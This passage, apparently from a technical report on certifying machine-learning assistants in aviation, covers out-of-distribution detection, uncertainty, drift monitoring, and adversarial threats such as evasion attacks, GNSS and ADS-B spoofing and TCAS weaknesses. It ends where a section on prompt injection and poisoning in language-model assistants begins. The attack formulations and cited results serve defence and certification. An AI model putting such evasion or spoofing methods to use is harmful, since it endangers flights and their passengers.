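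Galibert and colleagues looked for better ways to assess whether a data set is complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence this, then tested academic methods and commercial tools on small practice data sets, on larger ones they knew well, and finally on aviation data. No tool isolated even some of the factors. The results for tables and images were encouraging but needed expert interpretation. For speech, they used lists of numbers that a network computes from each recording, and the results were not helpful. They recommend using the operational design domain (ODD) to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's mistakes to find what is missing.

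Speech was one of three aviation applications in the project. It involved transcribing air traffic control instructions in several accents of English, including French and Chinese ones, with a target word error rate of 10 percent whatever the accent, noise or rate of speech. The word error rate is

(S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words spoken. The 10 percent is a goal, not a result, and it is looser than it sounds. If errors struck words independently, only 35 percent of ten-word instructions would come through without a mistake (0.9¹⁰). The measure also counts a wrong digit in an altitude the same as a wrong word in a greeting. And since an average of 10 percent could hide 5 percent for one accent and 15 percent for another, developers have to report each accent separately.

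The second application was finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft. The project aimed to detect all or most damage and stated the target as 95 percent accuracy. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much damage a model finds. If 2 percent of panels are damaged, a model that classifies every panel as undamaged is 98 percent accurate.

The third, a collision avoidance system for drones called ACAS Xu, uses a neural network in place of large tables of precomputed answers, so engineers can compare the network with the tables entry by entry. They can't do this for diversions or speech, because no such table of right answers exists. Werner and colleagues tested their ODD format on PYCASX, a related system that also uses networks to compress lookup tables. They report that the format gave finer detail than earlier ODDs for the same task, which is evidence that it is usable, but not that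 it makes a system safer. They also describe a hybrid design called Safety Net that corrects for what the compression loses.

### Inside the ODD but unfamiliar

Because of the empty combinations, an input can lie inside the ODD and still be unlike anything in the training data. Some inputs outside the ODD also resemble the training data. The table gives an example of each case for the diversion assistant.

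| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A summer thunderstorm closes the destination; 90 minutes of fuel and several large airports nearby | 45 minutes of fuel, one failed hydraulic system and snow at every airport within reach |
| Outside the ODD | A weather report three hours old that gives a light wind and clear sky | Two failed systems, and volcanic ash over half the region |

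An assistant needs both a range check and a learned detector that compares flights with the training data. The range check catches both cases outside the ODD, because the weather report is more than 60 minutes old and the ash case involves more than one failed system. It misses the snow case, in which each value is within its range and only the combination is new. The detector has a good chance of catching the snow and the ash, but it misses the old weather report, because a light wind and clear sky are common in the training data and the ranking model's inputs don't include the report's age.

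### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For a learned model, EASA uses the term when the training data do not cover the ODD adequately or the ODD itself needs refining. Developers can reduce it by adding suitable data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels, and some of it remains no matter how much data developers collect. The uncertainty is mostly epistemic in the snow case and mostly aleatory in a forecast of gusts at Birch.

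Engineers can estimate the two separately by training several models on the same task. If each model predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for some quantity, the total variance is

total = average of σ² + variance of μ

The average of σ² estimates the aleatory part, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic part. Suppose five models predict the flying time to Cedar. On a windy day on a busy route, they predict 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The aleatory part is 36 and the epistemic part is 0.4. On a route missing from the training data, they predict 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The aleatory part is 4 and the epistemic part is 50. The average prediction is 40 minutes on both routes, but more training data would help much only on the second.

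EASA asks developers to list the sources of uncertainty and classify each one. It addresses epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, mainly by requiring better data. Developers must reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practicable and assess its remaining effect on the whole system. For Cedar on the windy day, that could mean showing the crew a range of arrival fuel instead of one figure.

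### What EASA expects outside the domain

Even with good data, inputs can fall outside the domain because a sensor may fail or conditions may change. EASA's expected means of dealing with this, MOC SA-01-3, starts with monitoring to detect inputs outside the ODD or the OD. If an input is outside the ODD, the AI constituent needs a way to continue its intended behaviour. If it is outside the OD, the system can't perform its intended function, so EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

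Suppose visibility at Cedar drops to 500 metres, which is below the ODD's minimum but above the OD's. The ordinary software in the AI constituent could bypass the ranking model and list the airports that meet every company limit, nearest first. If a second aircraft system fails, the flight is outside the OD. The screen must then remove the ranking and alert the crew, who divert using their usual procedure.

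EASA considers the monitoring fairly simple when there are few inputs, as in a table of numbers, and much harder for images or language. A program can check whether a number falls between two limits, but no such limits separate normal NOTAM wording from abnormal wording. For such inputs EASA suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, a component that estimates whether an input resembles the development data. This matters for certification because, without such a check, good test results are weak evidence of how the system will perform on the next flight. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call checking that inputs fit the development distribution an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. Their report comes from a joint project of EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020 and 2021, on a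 system that finds other aircraft in camera images.

### How the main detectors work

Most detectors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar flights held back from training, for example so that 5 percent of them raise an alarm. This fixes the false alarm rate, but the detection rate still depends on which unfamiliar inputs turn up.

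The cheapest score is the model's own confidence. Suppose the ranking model gives each airport a raw score z and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The largest share is the confidence, and a low value raises the alarm. The conversion loses information, however. Raw scores of 5, 3 and 1 give a confidence of 0.87, and so do 2, 0 and −2, because only the differences between the scores matter. The energy score keeps the overall level:

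E = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

The energy is −5.1 in the first case and −2.1 in the second. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input, so an alarm set to trigger above −3 would go off only in the second case.

Both scores can fail badly on extreme inputs. In many networks, the simple curve in each layer leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. As an input to such a network moves further in one direction, the raw scores eventually grow in proportion to the distance. The gap between the top two usually grows as well, so the confidence approaches 1. A faulty fuel reading of 50,000 minutes could therefore produce a very confident ranking, though a range check would catch the reading.

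Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data, using the numbers in one of the network's later layers. Engineers run all the training flights through the network, record these numbers as a list h for each flight, and compute their mean μ and their covariance matrix C, which describes how the numbers vary together. The squared distance of a new flight is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

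For two numbers a and b with correlation ρ, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, the squared distance is (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²). Suppose ρ is 0.9, so that the two numbers normally rise and fall together. If both are one standard deviation above the mean on a flight, the squared distance is about 1. If one is one standard deviation above and the other is one below, it is 20. A detector can therefore find the snow case, where only the combination is unusual.

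The distance can detect only differences that appear in the layer's numbers. If the network never learned to distinguish night from day because almost all its training flights took place by day, a night flight can produce nearly the same h as a day flight. The distance is then small, so it triggers no alarm.

Ensembles use the disagreement between separately trained models, as in the example of the flying time to Cedar. Developers train perhaps five models from different random starting points, and the system runs all of them on each input and raises an alarm if the variance of their answers is too large. Running five models takes five times as much computing as running one, which matters on an aircraft's computer. The models also share their training data, so they can all make the same mistake. If every flight in that data avoided an airport because it was closed for building work that year,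 all five may rank it last after it reopens.

Conformal prediction produces a list of answers with a guarantee on its error rate. Engineers take n past flights that the model did not train on and compute α = 1 − p for each, where p is the share the model gave to the right airport. They sort these values in ascending order and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate they will accept. With 99 flights and ε = 10 percent, they take the 90th value. If that value is 0.80, the assistant lists every airport with a share of at least 0.20. Given shares of 0.55 for Birch, 0.30 for Cedar and 0.15 for Alder, it lists Birch and Cedar.

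Such lists contain the right airport at least 90 percent of the time, whatever the model. But this guarantee is an average, so the rate could be 93 percent for the nine-tenths of diversions that happen in ordinary weather and 63 percent for the rest. The guarantee also requires the new flight and the past ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, and distribution shift breaks this condition.

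The same idea can turn any score of how unusual a flight is into an alarm with a known limit on its false alarm rate. Engineers count how many of n past flights were at least as unusual as the new one, add 1 and divide by n + 1. With 99 past flights, a new flight more unusual than all of them gets 0.01. An alarm set to go off at 0.05 or less will do so for at most 5 percent of flights that are exchangeable with the past ones, but there is no guarantee about how many unfamiliar flights it will catch.

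### When detection cannot be learned

Some unfamiliar inputs are beyond any detector. Let P be the distribution of inputs inside the domain and Q that of inputs outside it. For every possible detector,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

If the values in old weather reports have the same distribution as those in fresh ones, P and Q are equal and the right-hand side is zero. A detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of fresh reports then also flags only 5 percent of old ones, which is no better than flagging reports at random. Adding the report's age to x would help, but using a more advanced network would not.

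Another difficulty is that developers usually have examples only from inside the domain. A useful detector has to accept some inputs that match no training example, or it would reject almost every normal flight. It might then also accept inputs from outside the domain, and nothing in the training data rules this out. Fang, Li and colleagues proved formal results of this kind in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), along with conditions under which detection can be learned. A claimed detection rate of 95 percent therefore means little unless the developer says which out-of-domain inputs were in the test.

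### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

A detector that performs as well in service as it did in testing can still produce mostly false alarms, because few queries may lie outside the design domain. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 queries, of which 100 are outside the domain. If the detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

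| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the domain | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 percent, are correct. If 10 queries in 10,000 were outside the domain instead of 100, the figure would fall to about 2 percent. To make half the alarms correct in the original example, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to just under 1 percent without losing any detections.

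How much false alarms matter depends on how often people use the assistant. An airline with 200 diversions a year would get about 12 alarms, 10 of them false, and few of its pilots would ever see one. A speech recogniser that handles 200 radio calls an hour would give about 10 false alarms an hour, and controllers would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar queries. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 90 of the 100 unfamiliar queries instead of 95 and raise about 25 false alarms, so 78 percent of alarms would be correct. Two scores computed from the same network are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

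A detector that flags queries outside the domain will flag some that the assistant answers correctly and miss errors made inside the domain. Suppose that, of 10,000 queries, 9,900 fall inside the domain and 100 outside, and that the assistant is wrong on 2 percent of those inside and 30 percent of those outside. It then gives 198 wrong answers inside the domain and 30 outside. Even a perfect detector would flag only 30 of these 228 wrong answers, because queries inside the domain are so much more common that they account for most of the errors.

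### Monitoring drift in service

A detector checks one input at a time, so it can miss a slow change in which every flight still looks normal. EASA calls the result "model drift", although in a frozen model only the operating conditions change. EASA's 2026 paper includes performance monitoring in the evidence that a system works within its declared domain. To prepare for this monitoring, objective SA-02 in Issue 02 requires developers to identify the data they need to record to detect declining performance and check that design assumptions such as the ODD still hold. Under SA-03, they set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. They also need to be able to trace a problem to its cause and trigger a correction.

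For inputs, a common metric is the population stability index, which compares the share of flights in each range during development (p) and in service (q):

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

Suppose that in the development data 50 percent of crews asked for advice with more than 90 minutes of fuel left, 30 percent with 60 to 90 minutes, and 20 percent with less than 60. In service the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent. The population stability index, which is zero when the shares are identical, is then 0.24. Developers have to find out why crews are asking later and whether the assistant's advice is good enough when fuel is low.

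The evaluation period must balance precision against early detection. With 50 diversions in a quarter, a true share of 20 percent can easily appear as 9 to 31 percent by chance. A full year of 200 diversions narrows the range to about 14 to 26 percent, but by then the change may be a year old.

Monitoring inputs can't reveal concept shift, such as a new crosswind limit that isn't among the inputs. To detect it, the airline has to check the advice, for example by having experienced pilots review each diversion afterwards. Comparing the advice with what the crew did is quicker but less reliable, because crews who trust the assistant may agree with it even when it is wrong.

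Small samples also limit what reviews can detect. Suppose an airline has 200 diversions a year, the assistant normally gives bad advice in 2 percent of them, and the airline investigates if reviewers find 8 or more bad cases in a year. The chance of a needless investigation is about 5 percent, but if the error rate doubles to 4 percent, the airline has only about a 55 percent chance of noticing within the year. Ten airlines that pooled their 2,000 diversions could set the threshold at 55 bad cases and would almost certainly detect the doubling, with a false alarm risk of 1 or 2 percent. They would need to use the same version of the assistant, and the pooled figure could still hide a problem that affects one airline's routes.

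An airline can collect input data faster by running the assistant in the background on ordinary flights, without showing the ranking to the crew. With thousands of flights a month, the airline would quickly notice that a NOTAM service had changed its wording or that a weather feed was arriving late. It would learn less about diversions, which tend to happen in worse weather and with less fuel than on an average flight.

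## Adversarial inputs through sensors, data links and voice

An attacker deliberately looks for a model's weak points, whereas changes in weather and traffic are unrelated to them. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. This differs from poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and from prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a language model reads.

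### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Training adjusts a model's weights w to make its cost L small. An evasion attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to make the cost large:

maximise L(f(x + δ; w), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the true input, y is the right answer, δ is the alteration, and ε is the largest alteration the attacker can make without someone noticing. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t minimises L(f(x + δ; w), t) instead.

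Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model scores a picture by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Random noise of 0.02 per pixel mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can shift every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that does harm, which moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. This is 100 times the effect of random noise, yet the picture looks almost the same. With n inputs, the ratio is √n. Neural networks are more complicated, but many behave much like a weighted sum when their inputs change only slightly.

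Passing a test with random noise is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand an attack. Tiny changes are probably a smaller problem for the diversion assistant's ranking model than for a camera system. If the ranking model has 25 numerical inputs, the ratio is only 5. An attacker would do better to make one large change, such as moving the aircraft's apparent position by 40 miles.

### What the attacker must know and reach

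Attackers with a copy of the weights can calculate which changes to an input do the most damage. Without the weights, they can still submit inputs and study the outputs. EASA calls this an "oracle" attack and warns that it can help attackers prepare evasion attacks or copy the model. Aircraft with the same software version have the same frozen weights, so an input that misleads one copy of the model will mislead them all until the next update.

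A digital attack alters the numbers just before they enter the model, so the attacker needs access to the aircraft's computers or their data. A physical attack alters the scene or the radio signal, and the alteration has to survive everything between there and the model. For a printed pattern, that means printing, placement and recapture by a camera, according to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026). The paper also cites work showing that differences between cameras strongly affect whether such a pattern keeps working. Attackers can allow for this by optimising the average over many conditions T, such as distances, angles and lighting:

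maximise the average over T of L(f(T(x + δ); w), y)

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers placed printed patches on or around cars and photographed the cars from above in different lighting. The patches lowered a detector's score for the presence of an object by anywhere from 25 to 85 percent.

The table compares five routes into an assistant. On none of them does the receiving equipment verify who produced the input.

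| Route | Is there a check on the source? | What the attacker needs | Who could receive the false input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | None in civil GPS signals | A transmitter that overpowers the satellites | The diversion assistant, through the aircraft's position |
| ADS-B position broadcasts | None | A radio within range | A controller's assistant, such as DIRC |
| TCAS collision avoidance | None | A radio within range and precise timing | An assistant that uses traffic alerts |
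| Voice radio | Only call signs and readbacks, which people check | A radio on the right frequency | AIR-DA, which follows radio instructions |
| Camera images | None for the scene, even if the camera is genuine | Access to the scene or to the image data | A taxiing or landing aid |

### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak, so a transmitter near the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming drowns the signals out, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that make the receiver calculate a false position or time. Crews usually notice jamming at once, but *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, states that spoofing sometimes triggers no cockpit warning. GPS losses recorded automatically through IATA's data-sharing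 programme rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025.

Those figures measure lost signals, and spoofing is harder to count. EASA put the number of spoofing incidents in 2025 at about 6,000, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which relays an Aviation Week article. The article also gives an estimate that spoofing happens 50 times as often as crews report it, which would mean about 300,000 occurrences. Reported spoofing has risen 193 percent since 2023, compared with 67 percent for jamming, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. Some of that growth may come from crews getting better at recognising and reporting spoofing.

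*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites a researcher's estimate that GPS jamming or spoofing affects about 900 flights a day. Spoofing can shift the aircraft's position on the map by miles, set off "pull up" warnings at a safe altitude, and disrupt clocks and weather radar. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often needed more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner flying 8 nautical miles a minute covers 240 nautical miles in that time, so it could leave the affected area and still lack a reliable position when it has to divert.

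GPS interference also occurs far from war zones. On 9 November 2026, seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport reported GPS problems, and Dutch air traffic control considered jamming the likely cause. One tracking service counted about 50 affected aircraft, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) cites a higher count that includes neighbouring countries. The interference lasted about 20 minutes and disrupted satellite-based approaches, but all seven aircraft landed safely.

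The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the crash of an air ambulance flight in New Mexico on 14 May 2026. The aircraft lost GPS at night while the military was jamming the area. A NOTAM in the crew's briefing had announced the jamming. The pilot asked air traffic control for a heading, and controllers had the military stop jamming. Controllers allowed the jamming to resume about ten minutes after midnight, once the crew had reported seeing their destination and had clearance for a visual approach. Five minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all four people on board. The preliminary report does not give a cause, so it would be premature to blame the jamming.

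Some military tests in that region involve spoofing. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), the US Army placed jammers around the test range to stop the false signals from misleading civil aircraft. The Army treated a missing position as safer than a false one. The same choice is reasonable for an assistant if the crew can manage without the missing information.

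### ADS-B and TCAS

Aircraft using ADS-B continually broadcast their identity, position and speed. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) describes how attackers can block genuine messages, alter them or inject messages from aircraft that do not exist. Suitable radios are cheap and widely available. The paper assumes an attacker who controls the whole channel, and therefore everything the controller receives. This is a useful worst case, but it is much harder to achieve than adding a few false messages. Cryptographic signatures would help, but *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that they require changes to the protocol and a secure way to distribute keys.

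ADS-B can also carry false data when no one is attacking ADS-B itself. An aircraft that accepts a spoofed GPS position may broadcast it, and a valid signature would only confirm that the message came from that aircraft. Jamming reduces the amount of data. The NTSB found that during the New Mexico flight, the interval between recorded ADS-B points grew from 2 or 3 seconds to about a minute. A learned model that predicts aircraft tracks would then have about a twentieth of its usual data.

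TCAS interrogates nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. These instructions are called resolution advisories. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, announced an advisory about the system on 21 January 2025. CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* covers version 7.1 and earlier, and describes two weaknesses:

- False radio signals can make non-existent aircraft appear on the display and may trigger resolution advisories. The weakness scores 6.1 out of 10 on version 3.1 of a common severity scale, and no mitigation is available.
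- With older transponders, an attacker posing as a ground station can switch resolution advisories off. This scores 8.2, but a newer transponder or the successor system, ACAS X, removes the weakness.

CISA considers both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory because they require very specific conditions, and it had no reports of anyone using them. Its advisory describes both as highly complex, but the detailed score for the second lists its complexity as low.

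A few weeks later, in the first week of March 2025, TCAS gave airline pilots ten false resolution advisories near Washington's Reagan National Airport, and three aircraft broke off their landings, according to a letter by two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that cites a briefing by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had operated outside the agreed radio limits. *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the FAA and a senator also named the Navy. But the Secret Service denied testing any such technology on 1 March, the date press reports gave for the alerts, according to FLYING Magazine's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The cause therefore remains in dispute, but nobody has suggested that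 anyone meant to deceive the aircraft.

### What these cases imply for a learned assistant

All these incidents affected conventional equipment. Near Washington, TCAS applied its rules to aircraft that did not exist, and causing this required no knowledge of neural networks. A learned assistant that takes its data from the same equipment is vulnerable to the same interference, however accurate the assistant is.

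Suppose the diversion assistant is on an aircraft with 80 minutes of fuel. With 30 minutes kept in reserve, the assistant's design domain allows airports up to 400 miles away. A spoofed position makes an airport 430 miles away appear to be 390 miles away, so it passes the range check even though every model works correctly. The crew would land there with about 26 minutes of fuel instead of the 31 they expect.

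A learned model may also be vulnerable to alterations too small for such checks to catch. The incidents do not show that anyone attacks aviation models in this way. IATA considers military forces the largest source of deliberate interference that seriously affects civil aviation, and much of the spoofing near war zones is probably aimed at drones. But the incidents show that false inputs are common enough for developers to treat them as a normal operating condition.

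The effects of GNSS interference on crews are also relevant to AI assistants. A pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes silence terrain warnings by hand, and the president of an international pilots' federation fears that crews will lose trust in critical systems. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post on an EASA community site, adds that crews may not know at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects the whole area. An assistant could help by comparing sources and telling crews which ones disagree, but it would make matters worse if it gave a confident ranking based on the false position.

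### Experiments on learned aviation models

Several studies of runway vision use a similar simulated task. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), a small aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second in a flight simulator. A camera on its wing takes a picture once a second, and a neural network uses the picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The designers reduced each picture from 32,768 pixels to 128 averaged values and fixed the mean brightness, partly to limit what an attacker could do. By the √n rule, where n is the number of input values, the reduction lowers the attacker's advantage over random noise from a factor of about 181 to about 11.

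*GUARDIAN* (2026) attacks a similar system. Earlier work had guaranteed that the system's network and steering rule keep the aircraft safe from most starting positions under normal conditions. Image changes limited to a size of 0.021 could still make the simulated aircraft break its safety limit. The rule steers the aircraft towards an estimated distance of zero from the centreline, so if an attack makes that estimate wrong by a constant 3 metres, the aircraft settles 3 metres to one side.

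This attack is not very realistic, because the attacker must keep changing the image data throughout the taxi, and someone with that much access could probably alter the steering commands directly. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found failures that need no attacker. It calculated the starting positions from which the simulated aircraft would become unsafe, and compared them with those for an ideal system that always knows its position. The camera system did worse near the left and right edges of the runway.

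*Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022) optimised whole scenes to make taxiing harder. One scene had a blurred centreline, as in fog, and another resembled night. An attacker cannot create fog, but it occurs naturally, so the method is more useful for finding hard test cases than for estimating the risk of attack.

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, added faint noise to recordings so that a speech model would misrecognize them as a word the attacker chose. The attack succeeded 87 percent of the time without knowledge of the model's weights, and in 89 percent of cases the noise did not change what human listeners heard. But it altered only the least significant bits of digital recordings, and noise on an aviation radio channel would probably mask such small changes. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches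 for Speech and Audio* (2023) separates digital attacks like this one from those played through the air. The 87 percent should therefore not be read as a success rate against AIR-DA. An attacker with a transmitter could also speak a false instruction, though the controller might hear it and object.

The closest experiments on traffic data concern cars. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reports that small changes to a vehicle's recorded path raised the error in predicting its next movements by about 150 percent. Smoothing the paths and training on more varied data reduced the error under attack by 28 percent, which left it about 80 percent above the original error.

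A similar attack might work on a model that predicts how fast aircraft climb. It could be easier in one respect, because an attacker could falsify ADS-B messages without flying an aircraft along the altered path. However, aircraft cannot turn or change speed as sharply as cars, and controllers often have radar data to compare with the messages. The 150 percent figure shows that prediction models can have this weakness, but it does not measure how large the weakness would be in aviation.

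### Adversarial training and cross-checks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training process. For each example, the developers search for the worst alteration within the limit, then adjust the weights to reduce the cost on that altered example:

minimise over w the average of max L(f(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested adversarial training on models that predict road traffic. The average error under attack fell from 5.09 to 2.73, while the error on unaltered data rose only from 1.86 to 1.91. In a test with a driving planner, the original model led to ten collisions and the retrained one to none. The gain in robustness outweighs the small loss of accuracy, but the error under attack was still about 47% higher than the original model's error on unaltered data. The training also covers only the types and sizes of attack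 that the developers included.

Cross-checks between sensors catch large false inputs better than small ones. IATA recommends comparing the satellite position with ground-based radio beacons, inertial navigation, visual references and air traffic control. Inertial navigation calculates the position from the aircraft's own measured movements, so a false radio signal cannot affect it directly. Its error grows with time, and the alarm threshold has to allow for that. If the threshold is 4 miles, a spoofer can shift the position by at most 4 miles without triggering the alarm. At 8 miles a minute, that is the fuel for half a minute of flight, and the ranking model needs to tolerate only that much error. This protection disappears if the inertial system uses GPS to correct itself, because the false position can then corrupt both sources.

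Another check examines the radio signal that carries a message. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* presents SODA, a detector that learns the small peculiarities of transmitters. SODA first looks for malicious messages and then checks whether the signal matches the aircraft identified in the message. A spoofer may be harder to distinguish from the real aircraft if their transponders come from the same manufacturer. Because SODA is a neural network, an evasion attack could target the detector itself.

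### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a declared range, whereas testing tries only some. Its best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the drone collision avoidance system. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced a verification tool called Reluplex and applied it to 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each had 300 internal units and five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property they checked was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

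Each unit computes max(0, z), so it is either off (z is below zero) or on (it passes z through unchanged). With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to check one by one. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds on z. Suppose z = 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Then z lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the unit is always on and the tool can ignore the off case. The tool has to consider both cases only if the bounds include zero.

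Newer tools calculate tighter bounds and can run on graphics processors, which lets them handle much larger networks. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2024. But proving a property of a network does not prove that the aircraft stays safe. In 2022, Bak and Tran analysed ACAS Xu's networks together with the movement of both aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate responses and an intruder that flies straight, and still found situations that end in a collision.

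Camera systems are harder to verify because no one can write down every picture a camera might take. One solution is to add a second model that generates a picture from the aircraft's position and passes it to the network. A proof then covers a range of positions instead of pixels. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) is part of this work. Such a proof holds only for pictures the second model can generate, so it may not cover a patch on the runway or dirt on the lens.

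Many proofs cover only a small ball around one input, as in the local robustness condition. For the diversion assistant, a ball of 5 miles around the reported position does not cover a spoofed position 40 miles away. Enlarging the ball would not help, because a real move of 40 miles should sometimes change the ranking. A local proof also does not show that the answer at the centre of the ball is correct.

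### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internal structure, so it also works for networks too large to verify. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer occurs with probability at least p, above one half, no alteration smaller than R can change it:

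R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. More noise means a larger σ but usually a lower p, because the model makes more mistakes on noisier inputs.

The system has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. If the model gives the same answer for 100 noisy copies, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.38. With 1,000 matching answers, the radius is about 0.62. An aircraft computer would therefore have to run the model hundreds of times for one guaranteed answer.

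A radius of 0.58 also covers only small alterations. A colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 0.58 spread evenly over them changes each by only 0.0026, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Changing every number by 0.02 gives a total size of 4.4, far outside the guarantee. A printed patch changes fewer numbers by much larger amounts, so it will usually fall outside as well.

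### Rating an attack

EASA's guidance AMC 20-42 requires a security risk assessment for aircraft systems. The industry standard DO-326A sets out the assessment process, and a second standard, DO-356A, gives methods for carrying it out. The applicant identifies what needs protection and how an attacker could reach it, then rates how severely an attack would affect the flight and how achievable it is. Severity is rated using the same classes as the safety assessment. Achievability depends on the knowledge, equipment and opportunity the attack needs and on the protections in its way. The more severe the effect, the harder the attack must be for the risk to be acceptable.

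A target such as 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour does not suit attacks, because they have no natural rate. A spoofer can choose to act when an aircraft is low on fuel. General computer-security scores cannot replace these targets, because they do not measure the effect on a flight. Of the two TCAS weaknesses, only the lower-scored one cannot yet be fixed.

If the safety assessment classes a wrong first-ranked airport as a major failure condition, the severity is the same whether the cause is a spoofed position, a forged weather report or optimised changes to ten inputs. The attacks differ in how easy they are to carry out. Spoofing already affects routine flights, and the spoofer need not know that the assistant exists. The optimised attack requires a copy of the model and access to the aircraft's data. Developers should therefore deal with the false position first, even though only the optimised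 attack exploits machine learning.

EASA adds three objectives for learned systems in Issue 02. IS-01 requires applicants to identify, for each AI-based system and its data sets, the security risks that affect safety, including evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. IS-02 requires them to document how they will reduce these risks, and IS-03 requires them to verify that the protections work. Separate rules cover the security of the organisations that design and operate the system.

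EASA describes evasion as finding small perturbations that cause large changes in the output. A position that is wrong by 40 miles does not fit that description, so an applicant working only from the list of attacks under IS-01 could miss it. The general assessment under AMC 20-42 has to cover it. EASA also wants learned systems to fail "safely and securely" under unforeseen attacks. For the diversion assistant, that could mean withdrawing the ranking whenever the satellite and inertial positions disagree by more than the threshold, and telling the crew which source it now treats as unreliable.

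## Language-model assistants: invented answers, hidden instructions and poisoned data

Much of the diversion assistant's input is text, such as NOTAMs, weather reports and company manuals. Some of it comes from people outside the airline, who could tamper with it without the radio transmitter needed to spoof a position. A language model can also misread text that nobody has tampered with.

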